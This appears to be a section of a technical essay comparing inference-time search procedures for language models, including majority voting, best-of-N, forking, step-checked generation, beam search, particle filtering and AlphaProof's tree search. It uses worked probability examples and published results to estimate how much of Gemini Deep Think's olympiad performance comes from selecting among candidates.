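"Tree search" has a much more consistent meaning. The survey, the ICAPS paper, and Qin and colleagues all use it only for methods that build and extend a tree of partial solutions, not for independent samples.

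### Is every choice among drafts a search?

If a procedure needs only alternatives, scoring and a decision to count as search, then a novelist who writes three opening paragraphs and keeps the best one has searched. A critic could fairly object that we learn nothing about Deep Think by calling it search in such a broad sense. This definition also makes the claim that very capable thinking requires search too easy to establish, because almost any careful system compares a few options at some point.

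The wide sense of search at least has a precedent in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook. The section *Local Search* covers problems with too many possibilities to go through systematically. Its methods start from a complete assignment of values and usually try to improve it. But one of them, random sampling, picks complete assignments at random until one satisfies the constraints and never improves any of them. An earlier edition, in *Searching for Solutions*, defines generic graph search by its frontier. Poole and Mackworth evidently saw no conflict in using both senses.

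Textbooks also distinguish kinds of search by whether parallel threads share information. Alex's Notes, a set of online study notes, quotes a passage on local beam search, which keeps the best few states at each step. In local beam search, "useful information is passed among the parallel search threads", while random restarts run independently. Both methods are search, and independent sampling resembles random restarts.

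I see no reason to exclude the novelist, and people do talk about searching for the right opening line. *Control vs Selection*, a post that builds on Demski's distinction, uses a similarly everyday example of selection, in which someone considers a few blueprints for a house and builds only one.

The wide definition still excludes systems that write only one draft, systems that write three and return whichever finishes first, and systems that grade their drafts but don't use the grades. It might also exclude Deep Think, if Deep Think merges its lines of reasoning into a new answer without ranking them.

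We can also measure how strong a search is. Demski describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, which is based on how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. With a perfect scorer, the best of N independent drafts beats, on average, a fraction N/(N + 1) of the drafts the same writer might have produced. The novelist's three paragraphs get her past 75% of them, and 32 drafts would get her past 97%. Her search is genuine, but the number of finished drafts she needs grows very quickly as the target shrinks. To beat all but one in a million, she would need about a million drafts.

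I think these replies are enough to defend the wide definition, but the critic is right that anyone who relies on it cannot assume that what we know about chess programs carries over. If Deep Think chooses among finished proofs, it searches in the way the novelist does, and it doesn't follow that it evaluates half-finished plans or goes back to options it had set aside. Someone who wants the olympiad result to refute the claim about search must be consistent too. That claim concerns procedures that compare options by their results, including choosing the best of several drafts, so the absence of a tree would not be enough to refute it.

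The most useful convention is therefore to call a procedure search if it has alternatives, scoring and a decision, and to report steering and return separately. Under this convention, independent sampling followed by a scored choice counts as explicit search because the candidates and their scores can be read in the harness's records, but it does not count as tree search.

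## The procedures compared, from voting to tree search

Voting, tree search and the procedures between them differ mainly in when they judge a candidate. An invented example shows how much this timing matters.

Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.7, regardless of the earlier steps. The chance that one chain of thought gets all ten right is 0.7^10, or about one in 35.

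### Judging only finished work

Majority voting needs the least machinery:

1. The model writes N complete chains from the same prompt.
2. The harness stores the final answer of each chain and ignores the working.
3. The harness counts how many chains reached each answer.
4. It returns the most common answer.

The only score is the number of votes each answer gets, which isn't known until the chains are finished. Suppose the ten-step proof ends in a number, so that chains can vote on it. Of 64 chains, fewer than two are right on average. If a mistake leads 5% of the chains to the same wrong number, that number gets about three votes and usually wins. Drawing more chains makes it even more likely to win.

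Best-of-N replaces the count with a verifier:

1. The model writes N complete chains, and the harness stores them.
2. The verifier scores each finished chain.
3. The harness returns the chain with the highest score.

With a perfect verifier, best-of-64 succeeds whenever at least one chain is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.028)^64, or about 0.84. The model writes 640 steps in total and wastes most of them. About two chains in three contain a mistake within the first three steps, but the model still writes the remaining seven steps of each.

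When the model aggregates, it writes something new:

1. The model writes N complete chains, and the harness stores them.
2. The harness puts the chains, or summaries of them, into a new prompt.
3. The model reads them and writes a new solution.
4. The harness returns that solution, or feeds several such solutions into another round.

This procedure doesn't require a score, although the model has to judge the chains somehow as it reads. It can also produce a correct proof when no single chain is entirely right, which selection cannot do. With three chains, the chance that at least one is entirely right is only 0.08. But suppose all three follow the same route, and an error at one step does not affect the next. Then the probability that every step is right in at least one chain is (1 − 0.3^3)^10, or about 0.76, and an ideal editor could combine the correct steps into a full proof. Real proofs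 rarely meet these conditions, and the editor would have to recognise the right version of every step. Checking steps during the writing takes the same skill, but here the model uses it only after generating all the text.

### Forking partway through

The three procedures so far all start every chain from the bare problem. A program can also let the chains share a beginning:

1. The model writes one seed chain, or the first part of one.
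2. The program picks a point in it and stores the text before that point.
3. The model writes N separate continuations of the stored text.
4. A vote or a verifier turns the finished chains into one answer.

Sharing the first steps saves text, but an error in them affects every continuation. If the model writes the first four steps of the example once and then 64 continuations of six steps each, it writes 388 steps instead of 640. If the beginning is sound, at least one continuation will almost certainly be right. But the beginning is sound only with probability 0.7^4, about 0.24, and no continuation can repair it. Even with a perfect final check, the procedure succeeds 24% of the time, compared with 84% for independent chains. Forking is worthwhile only if the shared part is much more reliable than the rest, or if something checks it first.

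Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, tested forking on real models. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step. The program then finds the point where its measure of the model's confidence is lowest. The model writes 32 continuations from that point, and a majority vote among them decides the answer. They compared this with a vote over 32 independent chains, using three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying contest with 30 questions a year, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

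Forking used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than independent sampling and cut the running time by 38% to 57%. Accuracy mostly stayed close. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% with forking and 80.1% without, and forking used 30% fewer tokens. The largest loss was on GPQA-Diamond, where an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 66.9% to 62.1%. These models evidently write much more reliable beginnings than those in the ten-step example, or forking would have lowered their accuracy far more.

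Al-Khalili and colleagues also report that later forks often coincided with higher accuracy, and that forks in the first two fifths of the seed text often did worse than no shared beginning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the program picked the fork separately for each question. The late and early forks therefore belong to different questions, and some of the difference may come from how hard those questions were. Another of their checks raises doubts about choosing the model's least confident point as the fork. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 86.0% whether they forked it there or at its most confident point.

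Fork-Think is a borderline case for the steering test, which a system passes if the scores of unfinished candidates influence what it writes next. The program scores unfinished text and uses the score to choose where the model resumes, but the score measures the model's uncertainty, not the quality of the text. A seed chain that went wrong in its first line gets 32 continuations, the same as a sound one, so the program doesn't give more computation to promising chains.

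### Checking after every step

Now suppose a perfect verifier reads each step as soon as the model writes it:

1. The model writes one step.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects it.
3. If the verifier rejects it, the program deletes the step and the model tries again, up to six times.
4. If the verifier accepts it, the program stores the step and the model goes on to the next.

The chance that all six tries at a step fail is 0.3^6, less than one in a thousand. The proof succeeds with probability (1 − 0.3^6)^10, or 0.99. Each step takes 1.43 tries on average, so the model writes about 14 steps in total. Best-of-64 needed 640 steps for a success rate of 0.84.

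All of the improvement comes from partial evaluation, because a mistake at step 3 means redoing one step instead of the whole chain. The advantage grows with the length of the chain. For a twenty-step proof, an unguided chain succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, while the step-checked procedure succeeds 99% of the time with about 29 steps.

A perfect step verifier is hard to get, though. Suppose the verifier passes every right step but catches only half of the wrong ones. Of every 100 steps the model writes, 70 are right and pass, 15 are wrong and pass, and the verifier deletes the other 15. A step that passes is therefore right with probability 70/85, or about 0.82, and ten in a row are all right with probability 0.14. That is about five times the probability for an unguided chain, but far below 0.99.

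| Procedure | Steps written, on average | Chance of a right proof |
|---|---|---|
| One unguided chain | 10 | 0.03 |
| 64 unguided chains, perfect final check | 640 | 0.84 |
| One chain, perfect check after every step | 14 | 0.99 |
| One chain, step check that misses half the mistakes | 12 | 0.14 |
| Twelve chains with that weak step check, then a perfect final check | 141 | 0.84 |

Even a poor step check can be useful if a good check follows at the end. In the last row, this combination matches best-of-64 while generating less than a quarter as much text.

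More generally, let a be the share of right steps that the verifier passes and b the share of wrong ones. A step that passes is right with probability

0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b)

If a and b are equal, this comes to 0.7, and the check only makes the model write more. If b is larger than a, the check does harm, because it accepts wrong steps more often than right ones. A verifier can be wrong quite often and still be useful, because its usefulness depends on how well its scores separate right steps from wrong ones. One that rejects half of the right steps but 95% of the wrong ones raises the chance that a ten-step proof is correct to 0.66, and the model has to generate about 27 steps to get there.

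### Beam search and particle filtering

Real step checkers usually return a number instead of a verdict. A process reward model is trained to score partial solutions. Ideally, its score for an unfinished chain is the probability that the language model will reach a right answer if it continues from there. A program then has to decide how much to trust the score.

Beam search trusts it completely:

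1. The model writes N different first steps, and the program stores them.
2. The scorer scores each partial chain.
3. The program keeps the M highest-scoring chains and deletes the others.
4. The model writes N/M different next steps for each chain that remains.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the chains are complete, and returns the one with the highest score.

Particle filtering uses the same kind of score but leaves room for chance. Each partial chain is called a particle:

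1. The program starts with N copies of the prompt.
2. The model adds one step, or one block of text, to each copy.
3. The scorer scores each partial chain, and the program gives it a weight, equal to its new score divided by its score before the latest step.
4. The program draws N chains at random according to the weights, with repetition allowed. A chain with a large weight may appear several times in the new set, and one with a small weight may vanish.
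5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the chains are complete, then draws one by weight or returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose four partial proofs have weights that give them a 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% chance of being picked at each draw. A beam search that keeps two always keeps the first two. A particle filter draws four times, so the last proof has a 34% chance of surviving the round (1 − 0.9^4). If that proof is the only correct one and the scorer rated it too low, the particle filter may still have it, but the beam search can't recover it.

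Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, prefer particle filtering when the scorer is unreliable, arguing that a method that always picks the highest score ends up with text that scores well without being correct. They report that on mathematics problems, accuracy grew 4 to 16 times faster with extra computation under particle filtering than under deterministic search methods. They class best-of-N as search and particle filtering as an alternative to search, although by the steering test particle filtering is closer to tree search than best-of-N is.

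Neither beam search nor particle filtering passes the return test. Once the program has dropped a partial chain, it cannot go back to it.

In the ten-step example with a perfect step check, six particles are enough for a success rate of 0.99, because the procedure fails only if all six go wrong at the same step. The model writes 60 steps, compared with 14 in the one-chain procedure, but the six particles can run at the same time, so the wait is ten steps long.

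Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give the method a mathematical guarantee and then test it. Their guarantee concerns the chance of each possible output. Ideally, a guided model would produce right solutions in the proportions in which the unguided model produces them, and never produce wrong ones. The error, measured as the largest gap between the ideal and the actual probability of any set of outputs, is at most

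√( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

H is the number of steps and N is the number of particles. C is the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the chance of eventual success, and D measures how far the scorer's judgements distort the proportions. A worse scorer therefore requires more particles, and doubling the number of steps requires four times as many.

For the ten-step example with a perfect scorer, C is 1/0.7 and D is 0, so about 14,300 particles would guarantee an error of no more than 0.1. Yet six particles find a correct proof 99% of the time. The gap is large partly because the formula is a worst-case bound, and partly because reproducing every kind of correct proof in its proper proportion is much harder than finding one.

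Golowich and colleagues also show that, with a perfect scorer, the ordinary particle filter needs a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of the solution's length, although a single chain with step-by-step rejection, as in the example above, would be enough. With an imperfect scorer, a single chain is no longer reliable. Even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth, on some problems any filter that ignores scores from later steps needs more and more particles as solutions get longer. Avoiding this entirely would require some form of look-ahead, in which the program tries out later steps before deciding what to keep now.

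The practical test used a small Qwen model to generate answers and a scoring model with 7 billion parameters. It compared particle filtering with 32 particles against best-of-32, with 100 runs per problem, on the 500 competition problems of Math500 and on two years of the AIME. On the vast majority of Math500 problems, particle filtering was right at least as often as best-of-32, and the AIME results were similar. The results are plotted problem by problem without an overall average, so the overall gain is hard to quantify.

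The comparison gives both methods the same number of chains but not the same number of scorer calls. Best-of-32 calls the scorer 32 times. On Math500, the particle filter called it after every block of at most 64 tokens, so 32 solutions of the maximum length of 2,048 tokens take at least 1,024 calls. Golowich and colleagues scored blocks instead of single tokens because these calls were the main computational burden. They also had to end each block at a line break or full stop, because the scores were often unreliable for text that broke off in the middle of a sentence or formula.

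In a controlled task where Golowich and colleagues could calculate the ideal scores, scorer error predicted sampling error well, with a correlation of 0.81. Surprisingly, on ten Math500 problems, scores that departed further from the ideal often led to higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that exaggerated scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, but also remove some right ones. The verifier in the example that rejects half of the right steps behaves the same way. When the goal is to find one correct proof, the benefit of partial evaluation therefore depends on how well the scores separate right work from wrong, and they need not be accurate as probabilities.

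### AlphaProof's tree search

A full tree search can also return to earlier states, and the best-documented example here is AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its search in enough detail to follow step by step in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

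Each node of the tree is a Lean state, which lists what the proof has established so far and what remains to be shown. Each branch is a tactic, a short command that changes the state. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads a state, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. One round of the search runs as follows:

1. Selection. Starting from the original problem, the program follows the most attractive tactic at each stored state until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded.
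2. Expansion. The network proposes several tactics there. Lean runs each one. The program discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and stores the new states.
3. Evaluation. The network estimates the number of tactics still needed.
4. Back-up. The program passes this estimate back along the path and updates the value and the visit count of every tactic on it.

The program repeats these rounds until Lean has verified a complete proof or disproof, or until the budget runs out. What makes a tactic attractive is the PUCT rule, the same kind of rule that Brenner and colleagues used for their cosmic-string search. Leaving out a temperature setting, the program picks the tactic with the highest value of

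Q + c · P · √(visits to all tactics here) / (visits to this tactic + 1)

Q is high if past rounds suggest that few steps remain. P is the probability the network assigned to the tactic before any search, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose tactic A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and eight visits, tactic B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.3 and one visit, and c is 1. A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7, and B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85. The program tries B next, although A has the higher Q. If B does poorly, its score falls and the program returns to A, whose earlier results it has kept.

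For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues adapted the method to proofs in two ways. First, AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can resume from any state it has visited, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and then search again from the new position. Second, it handles goals that split. To prove "P and Q", it must prove both parts, so it works first on whichever part looks harder and values the pair by that part. A beam search that ranked whole chains would have no natural way to record that P is finished and only Q needs work.

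AlphaProof therefore passes all five tests for search, and its records would contain every candidate and score. It lacks the perfect step check of the ten-step example, because Lean verifies only that each tactic is legal, and a legal tactic can still fail to bring the proof closer. The network has to estimate whether a state is on the way to a proof, and it can be wrong, so the stored alternatives are useful even with a flawless proof checker.

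More search helped, but the gains required much more computation. On a set of past olympiad problems without geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one TPU (Google's chip for AI computation) and 43.7% with twelve hours, which is 360 times as much computation. Training made a bigger difference. After its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

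The 2024 medal also depended on methods other than tree search. For each of the three olympiad problems it solved, AlphaProof spent two to three days on further training specific to that problem. A Gemini model generated variants of the problem, some of them simpler, and the network learned from its attempts to prove them. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini first guessed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, which is generate-and-test. Between the two olympiads, Google replaced a 3-billion-parameter network, a tree, a proof checker and days of extra training with a general language model that may or may not have searched, so the two systems differed in more than their use of search.

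### Where Deep Think's possible designs fall

Each of the four designs that fit Google's statements about Deep Think resembles one of these procedures. A fairly small change to any of them would add partial evaluation, which would let the design guide a proof while it is being written instead of only judging it at the end.

Sampling proofs independently and then having the model choose one is best-of-N with the model as its own verifier. If the harness instead paused every proof after each lemma, asked the model to grade the partial proofs, and replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest, the procedure would be a particle filter. The model, the number of proofs and the final selection step could all stay the same, so someone who saw only the finished proofs could not easily tell the two procedures apart.

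A design that merges independent samples into a new answer may use no score. It would still count as explicit search if the hypotheses in Google's description were short plans and Gemini, before merging anything, used its criticism of them to choose which to develop into proofs.

Repeated rounds are harder to classify because a complete draft can still be only input for the next round. If every draft goes into the next prompt regardless of quality, the system isn't using a score to guide the process. Once it uses a score to choose which drafts go forward, it is searching over whole drafts, much as local search does. It becomes a tree search only if it also stores drafts as branches and chooses which to extend.

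A 2026 experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gives an idea of how much this kind of steering helps. Every method started from the same ten finished drafts per problem, and the methods with revision then had five rounds. In the step-scored method, the same model graded each draft step by step. High-graded drafts tended to replace low-graded ones. A revision always replaced its draft if it scored higher, and occasionally did if it scored lower. This method reached 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 76.7% for a plain vote over the original ten drafts. The step scores added little when they only weighted the final vote, with no revision, and accuracy was 77.8%.

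However, the rounds of rewriting probably account for most of that gain, and steering by the model's own step scores added little. A rival method that repeatedly merged groups of drafts, without using step scores along the way, reached 87.8% on the same contest, less than one problem behind step-scored revision. Repeated merging led by 77.8% to 75.4% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament and trailed by 68.6% to 71.4% on 120 science questions. Step-scored revision was also the most expensive of the three methods, at an estimated $6.76 for all the problems, compared with $4.03 for repeated merging and $0.87 for the plain vote.

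Branching partway through a proof needs the smallest change to become tree search. If Deep Think judges only the finished proofs, it works like Fork-Think. If it grades each partial proof shortly after the split and gives the better ones more continuations, it is running a beam search or particle filter. If it saves the partial proofs it set aside, with their scores, so that it can resume one when the better-scoring ones fail, it is searching as AlphaProof did, but in ordinary prose instead of Lean and with the model's own judgement in place of the proof checker.

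## How much of the result comes from selecting

Even when a procedure counts as search, most of its success may come from how well the model writes the candidates, so we have to measure that separately from how well it chooses among them.

### Three success rates

The single-sample rate, p, is the probability that a model solves a given problem in one attempt. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N if the attempts are independent. The success rate after selection is the probability that the attempt the system returns is correct. It equals coverage multiplied by the probability that the selector picks a correct attempt when there is one.

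In the ten-step proof, p was 0.028 and coverage with 64 chains was 0.84. With a perfect verifier, the success rate was also 0.84. If the selector instead picks a right proof in only 60% of the cases where one exists, success falls to 0.84 × 0.60, or about 0.50. Selection errors account for the entire drop of 34 percentage points.

The selector still contributes a lot. When the 64 proofs include a right one, they include about two on average, so a blind pick would find one roughly 3% of the time. Without a selector, the overall success rate falls to 0.028, however many chains the model writes. The success rate is the chance that the 64 include a right proof multiplied by the chance that the selector then picks one, so neither the writer nor the selector has a fixed share of the credit. We can still measure the selector's gain over a blind pick, about 47 points here, and its loss against a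 perfect selector, 34 points.

Two models with the same average single-sample success rate can benefit differently from selection. One might solve each problem on half its attempts, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so both average 50%. With a perfect selector, the first model reaches 75% with two attempts, but the second stays at 50% even with a thousand.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 62.2% of single attempts on 167 programming problems. When they drew eight programs per problem and chose among them with the same tests that define a correct program, the rate rose to 77.8%. This method always finds a correct program if one of the eight is correct, so 77.8% is also the coverage, the share of problems with at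 least one correct program. No selector choosing among those eight programs could have added more than about 16 points.

Papers usually call the single-sample rate pass@1 and coverage pass@N, but Deep Think's pass@1 score already includes the effect of any selection Deep Think does internally.

### How far choosing can move the output

There is a limit to how much best-of-N can change what a model produces. Rank all the drafts the model might write by the verifier's score, and let u be the share of them that a given draft beats. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N drafts, the probability of falling near u is larger or smaller by the factor

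N · u^(N−1)

This factor is N at the top, where u = 1. No draft can become more than N times as likely as in a single attempt, because the model has only N chances to write it.

The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the factor and averages it over the drafts that best-of-N returns. For those drafts log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is

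log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64 this comes to 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.2 nats (4.6 bits). The formula is exact if no two drafts ever tie, and otherwise gives an upper bound. In the ten-step example, a perfect verifier gives only two scores, right and wrong, so many drafts tie and the actual divergence is 2.6 nats.

These figures don't measure quality. A verifier that always preferred the longest draft would shift the output just as far, but if length had nothing to do with correctness, the success rate would stay at one in 35. A few bits can still bring a large improvement, since going from one correct proof in 35 to certainty takes only 5.1 bits. But selection depends on the model already writing a correct proof now and then. If a model finds the proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 can raise its success rate to at most 64 in a million.

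The bound applies only when the system picks one of N independent drafts. Merging drafts, revising them over several rounds or checking steps as they are written can produce a text that the model would rarely write in a single attempt. Google's description of Deep Think fits merging and repeated rounds better than a single choice, so the bound probably doesn't apply to it.

### Deep Think's olympiad score

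The model card for the August 2025 release appears to include a direct measurement of Deep Think's advantage. On the six IMO 2025 problems, Google DeepMind reports that Deep Think earned 60.7% of the points, a bronze-medal score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary model, earned 31.6%. The system that won the gold medal scored 83%. OpenAI's o3 scored 16.7% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 21.4%.

The two Gemini scores measure different things, though, because Deep Think's is for one answer per problem and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is for the best of 32. The card doesn't include the method for choosing the best answer. If people marked all 32 and kept the highest mark, 31.6% is close to coverage. If a model picked one answer and people marked only that, 31.6% is a success rate after selection, and the other 31 answers may have included better proofs.

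MathArena's general procedure matches neither description exactly. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) explains that each model answers every question four times and the site reports the average. For proofs, two human judges independently mark each anonymised solution using a scheme that awards partial credit. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's olympiad test as best-of-4, which is different again.

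These accounts may be compatible. A score of 13¼ could be the average of four marked answers, each of which might have been selected from 32 drafts. If so, a model probably made the selection, because marking every draft by hand would have meant reading 768 proofs twice for each model tested. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and it remains unclear who or what selected the answers.

Deep Think seems to do more than pick the best of 32 Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts, whether a model or people made the selection in the comparison. If a model did, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only about half of Deep Think's points even with 32 attempts and a selector. Drawing several samples and choosing one can't explain that difference unless Deep Think drew far more samples or chose far better. If people kept the best mark of the 32, then even a perfect choice among ordinary Gemini proofs falls well short of Deep Think,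 which must have been writing better proofs.

The extra ingredient is much harder to identify because Google DeepMind changed the model and the procedure together. Like the olympiad system, the released model had extra reinforcement learning and a curated corpus of mathematics solutions. A model prepared this way might have scored much higher than 31.6% with a single chain of thought.

Separating the effect of the special training from that of parallel thinking would require scores for the ordinary model and the specially trained one, each with and without parallel thinking. The card gives only one score for each model, and the two scores come from different procedures. Deep Think also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (87.6% to 74.2%), and on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions (34.8% to 21.6%). A corpus of mathematics solutions is unlikely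 to explain those gains, but the reinforcement learning could.

### A judge that reads all the reasoning

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the independent researcher Johan Land provides the kind of breakdown that is missing for Deep Think. Land built a system for a set of visual puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and submit up to two guesses.

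Land's system collects up to 29 candidates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs get the puzzle as text, some get it as an image, and some write a program to solve it. The system then puts every candidate, with its full reasoning, into a single prompt. Three runs of GPT-5.2 read this prompt, and each ranks its top two answers. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two answers with the most points as its guesses. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 of the 29 candidates, so this is mostly self-selection.

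Land counted the results on 167 test grids from the public puzzles:

| Outcome | Test grids | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate is right | 144 | 86.2% |
| The two most common answers include the right one | 120 | 71.9% |
| The judges choose among the candidates | 127 | 76.0% |
| The judges may also write an answer of their own | 128 | 76.6% |

A simple vote missed 24 grids that had a correct candidate, and the judges recovered seven of them. On one of those seven, twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges found that the candidates differed only in what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used their two guesses to cover both possibilities.

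The judges also tended to fail by siding with a wrong majority. In another puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most candidates didn't account for the walls, but the judges favoured them and dismissed the few correct ones as outliers.

Letting the judges write their own answers helped on one grid, where none of the 29 candidates was right. In that case, aggregation produced a correct answer that selection couldn't have, but this happened only once in 17 uses.

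On a separate set of hidden puzzles, Land's system scored 72.9%, 20 points more than GPT-5.2 alone (52.9%). Replacing the vote with judges added about four points on the public puzzles. The comparison is rough because the puzzles differ, but it suggests that most of the gain came from collecting more candidates, and more varied ones, and then choosing among them in a fairly simple way.

Land acknowledges that these figures come from one run, which cost about $2,400, on the same public puzzles he had used to tune the system. He calculated the vote afterwards from the stored candidates instead of running a separate system. He also never tested whether the judges would have done as well from the final grids alone, so the value of reading the reasoning is unproven. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that could make such tests easier, because a researcher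 can keep the sampling method and change only the scorer. The scorer can be a separately trained critic, the model that wrote the candidates, or a measure of that model's confidence.

In Land's February 2026 snapshot of the official leaderboard, a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle, below GPT-5.2's 52.9% at $1.90. The underlying models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parallel thinking, but whatever parallel thinking added was not enough to bring Deep Think up to GPT-5.2's score.

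### Attempts that see earlier attempts

Land kept his candidates separate because they had become too similar when he let one stage pass hints to the next. His evidence was informal, but Gu and colleagues found the same effect in controlled experiments.

They compared parallel sampling with sequential sampling, in which the model receives one or more of its earlier answers and must try again. With the same number of solutions, parallel sampling did better on both the 2025 AIME and the programming problems. This is a little surprising, since sequential sampling gives the model more information.

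Parallel sampling could outperform sequential sampling because it normally ends in a vote or a scored choice, while a sequence returns its last answer. To test this, Gu and colleagues gave both methods the same selector. This narrowed the gap on the programming problems, because some sequences had found a right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. But the gap never closed, and with a perfect selector it sometimes grew, so sequences evidently had lower coverage to begin with.

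Longer prompts weren't the main cause either. When the researchers padded the prompt with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%.

Seeing earlier answers reduced variety: the models thought for much less time and tended to repeat themselves. On an AIME question whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 on its seventh and eighth attempts, in almost the same words. Sequential solutions also scored higher than parallel ones on measures of textual similarity. Gu and colleagues conclude that lack of exploration is a main cause of the gap. However, they compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal amounts of computation, and an attempt with less thinking uses less computation.

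In a further test, Gu and colleagues added earlier solutions to the prompt and then sampled new answers in parallel. A single new answer got better as they added earlier solutions, but sampling many answers helped less than it did when the prompt contained only the problem. If Deep Think works in rounds, each round may therefore improve the individual drafts but leave less to gain from selecting among them.

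Good feedback can offset this. When the researchers gave the models the errors from the full set of tests, sequential sampling caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. A proof in prose has no such tests, so written criticism would have to provide the feedback.

Whether parallel or sequential sampling does better also depends on the task and the training. Qin and colleagues held computation equal and found that parallel sampling did better on CountDown and backtracking did better on Sudoku. They counted a problem as solved if any of the parallel attempts was right, so their figures for sampling measure coverage, the accuracy it would reach if a flawless checker selected the answer. The models were tiny, with 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku.

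On CountDown, the backtracking model had learned to imitate the depth-first search that produced its training records, and that search solved only 57% of the puzzles. The equivalent procedure for Sudoku solved 98%, which may partly explain why backtracking did well there. When Qin and colleagues shortened the CountDown records by one step, so that the model had to work out that step without writing it down, the backtracking model performed about as well as parallel sampling. Its earlier, worse result seems to have had more to do with what it had learned to write than with working in sequence.

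### Attempts that turn out alike

Independent attempts can be nearly identical too, if training has led the model to use mostly one approach. In the ten-step example, suppose the 64 chains are only 16 different ones, each written four times. Coverage drops from 84% to 37%, and no selector can make up the difference.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, looked for this problem in a model they had trained with the Parallel-R1 method to split its reasoning into separate paths. They used GPT-5-mini to score how similar the two paths were at 1,156 places where the model had split in two. The score was 0.9 or higher for 61.8% of the pairs, and often the model had written the same argument twice in different words.

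Qian and colleagues blame the reward. If training rewards only a correct final answer, the model gains nothing by making its paths different, and every path drifts towards whatever has worked most reliably. Their remedy adds a small reward when the paths begin with different words. They call it Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT). Coverage on the 2025 AIME shows what is at stake:

| Complete solutions sampled | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Parallel-R1 | DPT |
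|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 33.3% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| 64 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| 256 | 56.0% | 50.9% | 57.0% |

Parallel-R1 does better than ordinary reinforcement learning when each model samples one solution per problem, but worse when each samples 256. Training improved the typical answer but narrowed the range of answers. Qin and colleagues noticed something similar on their puzzles, where reinforcement learning improved the sampling model's first attempt but made drawing many attempts less effective. Testing these models on single answers would not reveal that they benefit less from sampling many.

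The evidence for collapse is limited. It rests on another model's similarity judgments, a network with 4 billion parameters, and two paths at a time. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the five-point gap at 256 solutions is about one and a half questions. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, two paths with different opening words can still follow the same strategy. Using four paths instead of two wasn't clearly better, as single-answer accuracy on the AIME fell from 18.5% to 17.5%.

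Google may have trained Deep Think to avoid this, but it has published no measure of how much Deep Think's lines of reasoning differ. Without one, we would know little about how much choice the selector has, even if we knew the number of lines.

### Could one attempt be enough?

On some contests, selection can add very little. Balunovic and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 91.3% in 2025 over four competitions that ask only for a final answer. That figure averages four separate attempts, so it is a single-sample rate, and a perfect selector could have added at most 8.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more room to improve on at least one of the four competitions, where it averaged 58.1%.

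On olympiad proofs, however, the top models in the same evaluation that year earned slightly less than 40% of the points at the IMO. Epoch AI nevertheless thought Deep Think's performance there realised potential that earlier models already had. In the spring of 2025, models such as OpenAI's o3-mini had seemed to have much of the ability needed for hard olympiad problems without quite solving them. If so, a modest improvement in writing proofs, choosing among them, or both could have raised the score a lot.

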